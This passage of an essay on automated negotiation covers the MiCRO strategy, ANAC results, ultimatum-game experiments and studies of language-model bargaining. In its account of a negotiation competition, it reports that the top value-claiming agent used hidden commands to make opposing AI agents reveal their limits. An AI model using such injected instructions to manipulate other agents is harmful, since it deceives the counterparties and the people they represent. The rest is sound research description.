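4. If *m* is greater than *n*, the agent waits for its opponent to catch up. It accepts the latest proposal if that is at least as good as the worst offer it has made so far. Otherwise it repeats one of its earlier proposals, chosen at random.

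A MiCRO agent never proposes or accepts anything worth less than its reservation value. In the six-offer domain, two MiCRO agents propose A, F, B, D and C in turn, then agree on C in round 5. The two threshold agents that aimed for C from the start made the same proposals, but the MiCRO agents do so without a target or any information that C is a compromise.

The strategy uses only the order of the agent's own preferences, not how much better one offer is than another, so tripling the agent's utilities doesn't change what the agent does.

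### Why it is a best response to itself

In 2024 de Jonge proved that, under certain conditions, MiCRO is optimal against itself among all "consistent" strategies. Broadly, an agent with a consistent strategy makes new proposals in order from best to worst for itself, though it may repeat old ones. It also accepts any offer at least as good for it as one it has already proposed. Most negotiators who start high and concede gradually behave like this.

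The main condition is that the domain is balanced, which roughly means that two agents conceding at the same rate will reach a deal before either runs out of acceptable offers. For a simple version of the argument, suppose there are no ties and plenty of time. Let *k* be the smallest number for which the two agents' *k* favourite offers overlap, and suppose they share only one offer, *x*. In the six-offer domain, *k* is 3 and *x* is C. Two MiCRO agents will agree on *x*.

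Now suppose that agent 2 uses MiCRO and agent 1 uses another consistent strategy to try to get an offer *y* that it prefers to *x*.

1. Since agent 1 prefers *y* to *x*, *y* is one of its *k* favourites. It is therefore not one of agent 2's *k* favourites.

2. Agent 2 will not agree to *y* until it has proposed all of its own *k* favourites, including *x*. It will go that far only if it has received at least *k* different offers.

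3. Agent 1 makes new proposals in order of preference, so its first *k* offers also include *x*.

4. Both agents have therefore proposed *x*. When the second of them did so, the other had already proposed it and would have accepted. The negotiation must have ended with *x* before agent 2 was ready to agree to *y*.

The same argument works if agent 2 deviates. It doesn't use how much either agent values anything, so MiCRO doesn't need an opponent model. Each new proposal from a consistent opponent is further down that opponent's own list, so an agent can match these concessions just by counting them.

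A high reservation value can make a domain unbalanced. If agent 1's reservation value were 8 instead of 2, it would accept only A and B. Agent 2 would have to concede as far as B, its fifth choice, but under MiCRO it would stop after C because agent 1 would have nothing new to propose. They would reach no deal, though B would be better for both. Agent 2 could get 3 instead of 2 by continuing to concede when agent 1 does not, so MiCRO would no longer be a best response to itself.

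The two-offer domain with utilities (40, 60) and (60, 40) fails for a different reason. The agents' lists meet at both offers at once. If both agents use MiCRO, agent 1 proposes its favourite offer, receives agent 2's favourite and accepts it, getting 40. If agent 1 repeats its first proposal instead, agent 2 concedes and agent 1 gets 60. In a large domain with many similar offers, a single step like this usually matters much less.

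According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, the theorem's conditions typically hold in ANAC's competitions. IIIA-CSIC, de Jonge's research institute in Barcelona, publishes code that calculates a "balance index" for any domain, so researchers can check a domain before relying on the theorem.

### How to beat MiCRO

MiCRO can lose badly to an opponent outside the class of consistent strategies, even in a balanced domain. Suppose agent 1 knows agent 2's preferences and knows that agent 2 uses MiCRO. Agent 1 can then propose offers that agent 2 likes, but always one step before agent 2 is ready to accept them.

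| Round | Agent 1 proposes | Worth to agent 2 | Least agent 2 will accept | Agent 2's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 8 | 10 | proposes F |
| 3 | C | 6 | 8 | proposes D |
| 5 | E | 5 | 6 | proposes C |
| 7 | B | 3 | 5 | proposes E |
| 9 | B | 3 | 3 | accepts |

Agent 1 moves towards its own favourite among the eligible offers, but agent 2 counts each new proposal as a concession and concedes in return. Agent 1 ends with 12 instead of 7. Two MiCRO agents therefore do not form a Nash equilibrium of the full game, in which agents may use any strategy and know each other's utilities.

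The trick is risky against an unknown opponent, because agent 1 would get only 4 if agent 2 accepted D in round 1. The trick also requires information that ANAC's entrants do not have. The restriction to consistent strategies is therefore reasonable for agents that know little about each other, but an agent that has met MiCRO many times could learn to exploit it.

### MiCRO in competition

De Jonge introduced MiCRO in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark* (2022). In several experiments, MiCRO outperformed every top agent it faced from earlier ANAC competitions. Many of those agents used elaborate methods to estimate their opponents' preferences, so de Jonge concluded that the competition's traditional domains might be too simple for such methods to give an advantage.

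MiCRO also entered the 2022 league and finished ninth out of 19. Eleven of the entrants saved data about their opponents and adapted to them over repeated meetings, but MiCRO did not. Renting analysed a larger set of 427,500 negotiations and found that agents that learned this way clearly did better on average than those that did not. In the empirical game, however, MiCRO formed the best empirical equilibrium of all the submitted agents. It came second out of 15 when it entered again in 2023.

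Depending on the measure, the results of the 2022 league support either the claim that learning helps or the claim that the best choice is an agent that does not learn. Renting concluded that rankings based on averages are not robust enough, but that there is no clear alternative.

### Three agents at the table

*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (October 2025) extended the strategy to three agents, who take turns making offers and must all accept a deal. With several opponents, a MiCRO agent has to decide whose concessions to match. If it matched the opponent that had conceded most, two MiCRO agents could keep conceding to each other while a stubborn third agent conceded nothing and benefited. The strategy therefore compares *m* with the smallest number of new offers made by any opponent.

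This rule could cause a deadlock. An agent whose turn it was to concede might accept another agent's proposal instead of making a new one. If the third agent then rejected that proposal, no agent's concession count would have changed, and all three could repeat the same moves until the deadline. The researchers solved this by counting an acceptance as a concession too.

They tested MiCRO against Atlas3, PonPoko and AgreeableAgent2018, the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions. They could not run the 2016 winner, Caduceus, in their software, so it is missing from the empirical game. On ten domains from 2015, they tested all 20 possible line-ups of three agents, including those with copies of the same agent, and all six ways of assigning the utility functions.

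| Agent | Average utility | Average when a deal is reached | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 0.875 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent | 0.805 | 0.817 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko | 0.796 | 0.881 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 0.765 | 99.0% |

MiCRO came first, though the researchers note that its lead over AgreeableAgent may not be statistically significant. PonPoko got more from its deals but more often failed to reach one. Atlas3 nearly always reached a deal and had the lowest average.

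In the same data, including one entrant changes the ranking of the others. Without MiCRO's negotiations, PonPoko averages 0.833 and AgreeableAgent 0.826. With them included, AgreeableAgent is ahead. Sequential elimination removes Atlas3, then PonPoko by a margin of only 0.003, then AgreeableAgent, so it gives the same order as the averages.

The researchers then looked for empirical equilibria. The next table shows the average utility of a third agent for five of the ten possible pairs of opponents.

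| The other two agents | AgreeableAgent | Atlas3 | MiCRO | PonPoko |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO and MiCRO | 0.7165 | 0.7591 | 0.8369 | 0.6146 |
| PonPoko and PonPoko | 0.7267 | 0.7091 | 0.7435 | 0.7460 |
| AgreeableAgent and MiCRO | 0.7587 | 0.7011 | 0.8068 | 0.8059 |
| AgreeableAgent and PonPoko | 0.7611 | 0.7203 | 0.8387 | 0.8195 |
| MiCRO and PonPoko | 0.7005 | 0.6876 | 0.6313 | 0.6927 |

There are two pure equilibria, one with three MiCRO agents and one with three PonPoko agents. The MiCRO equilibrium is better for everyone, with an average of 0.8369 against 0.7460. It is also much more secure, since an agent that left it would lose at least 0.078, while one that left the PonPoko equilibrium for MiCRO would lose only 0.0025. That loss is smaller than the standard errors of the overall averages, which are between 0.003 and 0.004, and the figures in this table come from fewer negotiations,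 so the PonPoko equilibrium could easily be due to measurement error.

A third combination of choices is just as close to being an equilibrium. If one designer chooses MiCRO, another AgreeableAgent and the third PonPoko, the first two are playing best responses, and the third could gain only 0.0009 by switching to MiCRO. The data therefore strongly support the MiCRO equilibrium but provide little evidence about whether there are one, two or three equilibria.

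The paper exaggerates when it calls MiCRO "strategically dominant or at least highly competitive". A dominant strategy would be a best response to every pair of opponents, but MiCRO is a best response to four of the ten pairs. Against one MiCRO agent and one PonPoko agent, it is the worst of the four strategies.

### What the benchmark can settle

De Jonge offers MiCRO as a tool for assessing domains and other agents, which it does well, and does not recommend it for practical use. If a program with a detailed opponent model can't beat a strategy that only counts offers, either the model isn't helping or the domains give it no advantage. Either finding is useful, and we can reach it without deciding which equilibrium is correct.

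MiCRO is less convincing as a way to decide which deal two agents should reach. It leads to C in the six-offer domain, but the threshold strategies for B and D are also consistent, so the equilibria that end in those offers remain. The theorem shows that matching concessions one for one is stable, without ruling out other stable patterns of concession.

Counting offers also makes the result depend on which offers are listed. Suppose someone adds three new offers to the six-offer domain, each worth 0 to agent 1 and more than 10 to agent 2. Agent 1 would never accept them, and C still has the largest product of gains. But agent 2 now has three more offers to propose before it reaches F. Agent 1 makes real concessions in return for these worthless ones, and two MiCRO agents agree on D instead of C. A company that helped to draw up the list of possible contracts could therefore gain by adding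 variants of its own favourite.

Agents that aim for the same deal can also fail to reach it. Fixed proposes C in every turn, and two MiCRO agents agree on C, so both agents seem to favour the same compromise. When MiCRO meets Fixed, it counts C as one new offer, makes two proposals of its own, and then waits for a second new offer, which Fixed never makes. C is still worth less to MiCRO than the worst offer it has proposed, so it refuses C until the deadline, and each side gets 2.

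## Which agreements people and machines reach

Much of the argument over which equilibrium to expect depends on how negotiators behave. Experiments can test whether they still refuse deals that would leave them better off than no deal when time runs out, whether they learn from experience to stop, and whether agents built separately aim for the same deal. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can now bargain in ordinary text.

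### Refusing the last offer

The last round of an alternating-offers negotiation is an ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal, with rejection leaving both with nothing. A responder who wants only money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knows this should offer the smallest such amount.

People do not play this way. Oosterbeek and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in 2004 and found that proposers typically offer around 40 per cent of the total. Responders often refuse offers below 30 per cent, which considerably weakens the last proposer. Suppose the seller of the machine is sure that the buyer would accept a final price of €420, which leaves the buyer 40 per cent of the gain. Asking €499 would leave the buyer €1, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above 120/199, or about 60 per cent.

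Proposers seem to act more from caution than from kindness. In a 1995 experiment, Bolton and Zwick made the players more anonymous, and the share of outcomes that matched the self-interested equilibrium rose from 30 to 46 per cent. When they took away the responder's power to punish, the share rose to nearly 100 per cent.

A responder who refuses a low offer may be carrying out a credible threat rather than an empty one. If accepting €1 feels like an insult that the responder would pay more than €1 to avoid, the responder prefers to refuse, and the experimenter has written down the wrong utilities. Refusals also depend on the size of the sum. Players in Indonesia turned down offers of US$30, about two weeks' wages, but in a 2011 experiment in India with stakes of up to 40 weeks' wages, refusals almost disappeared. People appear to weigh fairness against money and to accept unfair offers when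 the sum is large enough.

*Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), a theoretical paper, considers people who ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Each person chooses an offer and a minimum acceptable share before learning which role they will have. Someone who offers 30 per cent but refuses anything below 40 would never reach a deal with a copy of themselves, so this reasoning discourages people from setting a minimum above their own offer. It resembles de Jonge's argument about agents that play both roles, but it does not determine a division, because someone who offers 50 per cent and refuses anything below 50 would reach a deal with a copy of themselves, and so would someone who offers 1 per cent and refuses anything below 1.

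To show that people carry out empty threats, an experimenter would need to measure the responder's utility independently of the refusal. This is easier with programs, because a designer can make profit a program's only objective.

Language models with such instructions rarely fail to reach a deal that would benefit both sides. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer always valued the goods more than the seller did. In each round, buyer and seller named a price at the same time and sent a message. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint. After six rounds without a deal, both got nothing. Each model played both sides, 80 times under each of four conditions, and only 11 of the 1,600 negotiations failed. On average, deals took 2.3 to 4.8 of the six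 rounds.

Other instructions produce many more breakdowns. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), 330 of 1,080 negotiations, or 31 per cent, ended without agreement. Pairs with fairness-oriented objectives generally agreed more often than pairs of aggressive agents. The conflict escalated in all 330 failures and in about 20 of the 750 successes (2.7 per cent), so about 6 per cent of the negotiations that escalated ended in a deal. According to the paper, this association does not show that escalation causes failure. These figures are agreement rates, so they do not depend on a choice of equilibrium.

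Irrelevant details of a prompt can also affect which offers a model refuses. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models text meant to induce an emotion, then asked them to accept or refuse every whole-number offer below half the pot, for pots of different sizes. Most models refused more often when the text was meant to induce sadness or disgust, as people do. The paper raises the possibility that the models are reproducing descriptions of human experiments from their training data. Either way, a designer who uses such a model has not fully specified which offers it will refuse.

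*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. The statistical agents earned the most, although others often refused their aggressive proposals. People and language models earned similar amounts, but the models proposed cautiously and accepted most offers. Average earnings would not show this difference, which would matter to anyone bargaining with either group.

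### What experience does to a threat

Learning can stop before players give up threats that would hurt them to carry out, because a threat hurts the player making it only when the other side tests it.

Suppose many pairs play the last round of the six-offer domain. Proposers, who have agent 1's utilities, offer either B or C. All responders accept C, but some refuse B. People copy others in their own role who earn more, at a rate proportional to the difference in earnings. Let z be the share of proposers who offer C, and y the share of responders who refuse B.

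A proposer gains 5 from offering C and an average of 10(1 − y) from offering B, so C spreads when more than half of responders refuse B. A responder who refuses B gives up a gain of 1 each time B comes up. The shares therefore change over time as follows:

dz/dt = z(1 − z)(10y − 5)

dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(1 − z)

Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating shows that z stays proportional to [y(1 − y)]⁵.

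If half the proposers offer C at the start and 90 per cent of responders refuse B, the population moves towards a state in which every proposer offers C and 88 per cent of responders would still refuse B. Because nobody offers B, refusing it does not lower responders' payoffs, and they have no reason to change. The population has learned a Nash equilibrium that is not subgame perfect. If only 60 per cent refuse B at the start, the share of proposers offering C rises to 61 per cent, but then the share of responders refusing B falls below half, proposers switch to B, and refusal dies out. When half the proposers start by offering C, the population reaches the first outcome only if more than 68 per cent of responders initially refuse B.

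Mistakes make the equilibrium at C less secure. If 1 per cent of proposers always try B, the responders who refuse it keep losing a little until they are fewer than half, and the equilibrium collapses. Newcomers can prevent this. If newcomers replace 1 per cent of responders in each unit of time, and 80 per cent of the newcomers refuse B, the share of responders who refuse it settles at about 55 per cent, which is enough to maintain the equilibrium at C.

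A good test of whether experience removes threats would repeatedly match players with strangers, tell them which round is last, and ensure that low offers continue. The players should be strangers because when the same two people meet repeatedly, refusing early can be a sensible way to get better offers later. Cooper and Dutcher's 2011 review of ultimatum experiments suggests that experience does not remove threats among people. Experienced responders were more likely to accept high offers and to refuse low ones.

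*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) had 300 pairs of language-model agents play ten ultimatum rounds. The mean offer fell from 40.0 to 26.9. Refusals rose to 19.0 per cent in round 7, then fell to about 2 per cent by the end. The fall could reflect learning, but it could also occur if agents refused offers to get better ones later, since this becomes less useful as the last round approaches. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the proposer offers either nothing or the smallest coin. Offers stayed well above that level, but an ultimatum game has many other Nash equilibria, and an average offer of 26.9 does not rule them out.

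Chang trained one neural network to make offers and another to accept or refuse them, rewarding them for the deals they reached. Against opponents that react to the other side's behaviour, the networks in some cases learned non-credible threats that forced a fairer deal. This makes sense because the training rewards a threat whenever the opponent gives in, whether or not the network would gain by carrying it out.

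Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more. Training it as a buyer lowered prices by about 45 per cent of the available surplus in the condition it trained on. Training it as a seller raised them by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the training method. With the more effective method, the average price exceeded the most the untrained buyer should have paid, so the buyer lost money on average. This cannot happen in a Nash equilibrium, because the buyer would do better by refusing to trade. The result is stronger evidence of the untrained buyer's failure to walk away than of the strength of any threat.

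They then trained a single copy of the model to play both roles against itself, much like de Jonge's case of an algorithm that meets its own copy. Every deal in this game has the same total gain, so maximising that total would require the two sides to trade but would not determine the price. Instead, the trained agents favoured the seller and closed fewer deals, which lowered the total gain by up to 14 per cent of the surplus. A larger model might or might not do better, since they trained this one with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

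### Agents trained apart

An agent is in self-play when it negotiates with a copy of itself or the partner it trained with, and in cross-play when it negotiates with an agent trained separately. Cross-play is the better model of two firms that each build a negotiator.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) ran an early test in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In their simplest game, two players repeatedly choose X or Y. They get 4 and 1 if both choose X, 2 each if both choose Y, and nothing if they differ. The product of the two payoffs is 4 whether they agree on X or Y. Either choice can be an equilibrium, and each can be defended on principle, X for its larger total and Y for its more equal split.

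Stastny and colleagues also used a game in which two agents move around a grid and collect coins. The agents can collect some coins only together, and these benefit one agent more than the other. The researchers trained some agents to seek the largest total reward, others to avoid inequality as well, and a third group to switch between these two aims when the other agent seemed to follow a different one. The next table gives the agents' joint scores, where 1 is the best possible.

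| Agent in one role | Other agent seeks the largest sum | Other agent avoids inequality | Other agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the largest sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Avoids inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When agents with different aims met, the score was 0.12 with one assignment of roles and 0.92 with the other. The same pattern appears in the game between sum-maximisers and product-maximisers, where negotiation breaks down only when each agent's principle favours its own role. A test with only one assignment of roles could have found either a severe failure or no problem, depending on which assignment it used.

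The researchers scored each pair by whichever of the two aims it served better, so the result depends little on which aim is used to judge it. The score of 0.12 is therefore a failure on both aims.

Some of the other agents learned without an explicit fairness goal. In the game with X and Y, separate training runs of the same algorithm settled on different agreements, and agents from different runs then failed to cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has only one cooperative outcome, they all cooperated. Sharing a training method is therefore not enough to make agents choose the same equilibrium.

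Flexibility helped, but an agent willing to follow either aim will end up following its opponent's if the opponent accepts only one. A designer who expects flexible opponents therefore has a reason to build an agent that accepts only one aim. If both designers reason this way, their agents will again hold out for different deals.

### Language models and the even split

Different companies trained today's language models, but on overlapping collections of human writing, so the models may have learned some of the same conventions, most obviously splitting the difference. *Used Car Salesbots?* gives the clearest evidence. The next table shows average shares of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero.

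| Model | Buyer's share when both know both limits | Buyer's share when only the seller knows both | Seller's share when only the buyer knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% |

With full information, all five models came close to an even split, which is the Nash bargaining solution in this case. Miceli-Barone and colleagues rightly say that this solution is a reference point and not the equilibrium of their game. Their game, like Nash's demand game, has an equilibrium for every price between the two limits. Agreements near the middle are therefore evidence that the models follow a convention, but not that they play equilibrium strategies in general.

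It is also weak evidence for Nash's principle over its rivals. When two sides divide money and value every dollar equally, choosing the largest product, applying the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and splitting the money in half out of habit all give the same price. The six-offer domain would at least separate the largest product from the largest sum. A convincing test would have teams build agents independently, then match them in such domains, with each agent playing both roles. If the agents consistently chose the same offer, that would support the principle that predicts it.

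In the columns on private information, the side that knew less got more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compared this with theories in which the informed side takes most of the surplus, but those theories concern somewhat different rules. Another equilibrium of this game might explain the result.

The models were not playing any equilibrium. In the bag of rice negotiation, the seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10, and the buyer's anywhere from $2.10 to $3.00. Suppose that only the seller knows both limits. If nearly every negotiation ends in a deal, sellers with low limits must get about the same average price in equilibrium as sellers with high limits, because they could always copy them. Sellers whose limit is close to $2.10 will not accept less than their limit, so the average price must be about $2.10 or more. This leaves the buyer at most about half the surplus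 on average. The models playing the buyer got 58 to 70 per cent, and at least 97.5 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal. The same argument applies with the roles reversed, when only the buyer knows both limits. It holds for every equilibrium, whatever the order of offers.

In about two-thirds of negotiations, the uninformed side opened with a price beyond the other's true limit, compared with 5 to 7 per cent under full information. The informed side could have held firm but opened more softly and conceded more, so the other side's ignorance worked like a commitment. When the researchers removed the messages in a test with GPT-5.2, leaving only prices, the uninformed side still came out ahead, although the buyer's advantage shrank by about half.

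*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* found a similar weakness in contracts with several issues. The models correctly worked out the other side's preferences, but this did not reliably get them a better deal. Opening offers influenced the final agreements more than the agents' utilities did. Requiring a model to state a demand in return for each concession made its individual moves look more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

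People also seem to favor even splits. *Information Bargaining* (2025) describes a large dataset from 2020 in which people accepted equal splits more often and more quickly than slightly unequal ones, in both single and repeated encounters. Such a small difference would hardly matter to a purely self-interested responder.

### When different models meet

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), Yao, Zou and Hawkins tested whether pairs of different models do worse than pairs of the same model. Two agents needed materials from a shared supply to complete their own projects. Each could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If the orders exceeded the supply, neither earned anything. The researchers ran 720 games of four rounds each. The next table shows the games in which the agents' interests conflicted most.

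| Pair | Earnings as a share of the best total | Rounds that reached the best total | Rounds in which orders exceeded supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 68.2% | 38.4% | 22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 63.7% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 56.8% | 32.5% | 38.8% |
| Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini | 79.8% | 34.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini and Qwen | 74.0% | 31.9% | 16.9% |
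| Qwen and Sonnet | 63.8% | 21.9% | 29.4% |

Mixed pairs earned at least as much in total as the stronger of their two models did when paired with itself. This appears to reverse what Stastny and colleagues found, but only when measured by total earnings. Mixed pairs reached the best total in an average of 29 per cent of rounds, compared with 33 per cent for same-model pairs. They earned more mainly because they collided less often.

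The benchmark here is the largest total reward, which several allocations reach. Some of these favour one agent and some the other, so two agents could take turns being favoured. They rarely did. The higher earner changed from one round to the next only 16 per cent of the time, and changed every time in only 2 per cent of four-round games. In about one round in eight, both agents asked for the same amount of a shared material, and nearly half of those rounds fell short of the largest total.

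Exchanging messages helped the models a great deal. When their interests conflicted most, they earned 63 per cent of the best possible total with messages and 18 per cent without. More information helped less. Yao and colleagues ran another 120 games between GPT-5 Mini and Qwen in which each model saw the other's projects from the start. Earnings rose from 80 to 85 per cent of the best total, but the models still had trouble settling on a plan. They reached the best total in 50 per cent of rounds, down from 53, and were twice as likely as before to repeat a poor allocation when they could have improved it.

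The earlier and broader *GLEE* (2024) found that same-model pairs were as efficient and as fair as mixed pairs across its bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. Together, the two studies give no reason to expect that two different language models will fail as badly as Stastny's agents did. But both studies used general-purpose models, so they do not show that firms which train their own models for profit will do as well.

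### A competition and some rankings

In the largest test of separately designed negotiators, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a single model, GPT-4o-mini. It is a small model, and newer ones have long since surpassed it. The researchers paired every set of instructions with every other to negotiate the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, for about 120,000 negotiations in total.

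The researchers rated how strongly each set of instructions stressed warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals than cold agents but got less from the deals they reached, while dominant agents got more. This is the same trade-off between insisting and conceding, and the best balance depends on which other agents enter.

The organisers scored agents on the value they won, the total value created, the other side's impression and the number of turns, without using an equilibrium as a reference. Which agent won depended on the measure. The agent that claimed the most value for itself used hidden commands to make its opponents reveal what they would accept. Its opponents rated it so badly that it fell into the bottom 4 per cent on impressions and lost the overall prize. The winner planned carefully before each negotiation and kept its plans secret. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of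 its negotiations, which was among the highest rates in the competition, so even the best agents often failed to reach a deal.

*From Chats to Markets* (2026) shows how the choice of measure can change a ranking of models. On 160 tasks, Claude came within 5 per cent of the largest possible total 21.2 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 14.5 per cent of the time. A second measure also requires the product of the two sides' shares to be at least 0.20, which on the frontier means that neither side gets less than 28 per cent. On that measure the models almost tie, at 8.5 and 8.1 per cent. Claude is better at creating value, but more of its deals are lopsided, so it should rank first only for someone who regards every efficient deal as equally good, and about level with GPT-5.4 for someone who also cares about the division.

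Equilibrium analysis of measured results faces the same difficulty. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had nine versions of language models, a trained agent and some simple rule-based agents divide items that each side valued differently. They looked for empirical equilibria among these agents and repeatedly resampled the data to measure uncertainty. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best balance of total welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid rule-based agent called Tough exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models.

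As in any empirical game, the equilibria that Smithline and colleagues found could change if someone added an agent, such as one that exploits o3-mini. Tough's success against some models depends less on which agents are included, since it comes from direct encounters.

Two solution concepts can yield different recommendations for the same agents and measured payoffs. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024), a program chose the tone in which a model should negotiate a trade of fruit. The program repeatedly added new tones, estimated the payoffs from simulated conversations and solved the resulting game. It finally chose "calm" when it used the Nash bargaining solution, but made a different choice when it used an equilibrium concept.

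A few studies use games with a more definite theoretical prediction. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested language models in a supply chain where one side has private information. Its benchmark is an equilibrium in which rational agents agree within two rounds whenever trade is worthwhile. More capable models realised more of the available surplus and were less likely to sign contracts that left them worse off than no deal. The finding about bad contracts doesn't depend on which equilibrium is chosen, since an agent can always refuse such a contract. The finding about surplus depends little on that choice, because it measures the total the two sides realise and not how they divide it.

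A benchmark for the division is harder to justify. The same paper uses Rubinstein's formula only to show how patience would determine the division of the surplus if both sides knew everything. The formula would be a poor standard for programs that exchange offers within seconds, because van Damme and colleagues' result implies that, at ordinary interest rates, every division of even a large sum is then an equilibrium. An evaluator who wants a single right answer has to impose a substantial cost of delay, and the models' scores then apply to negotiations with that cost.
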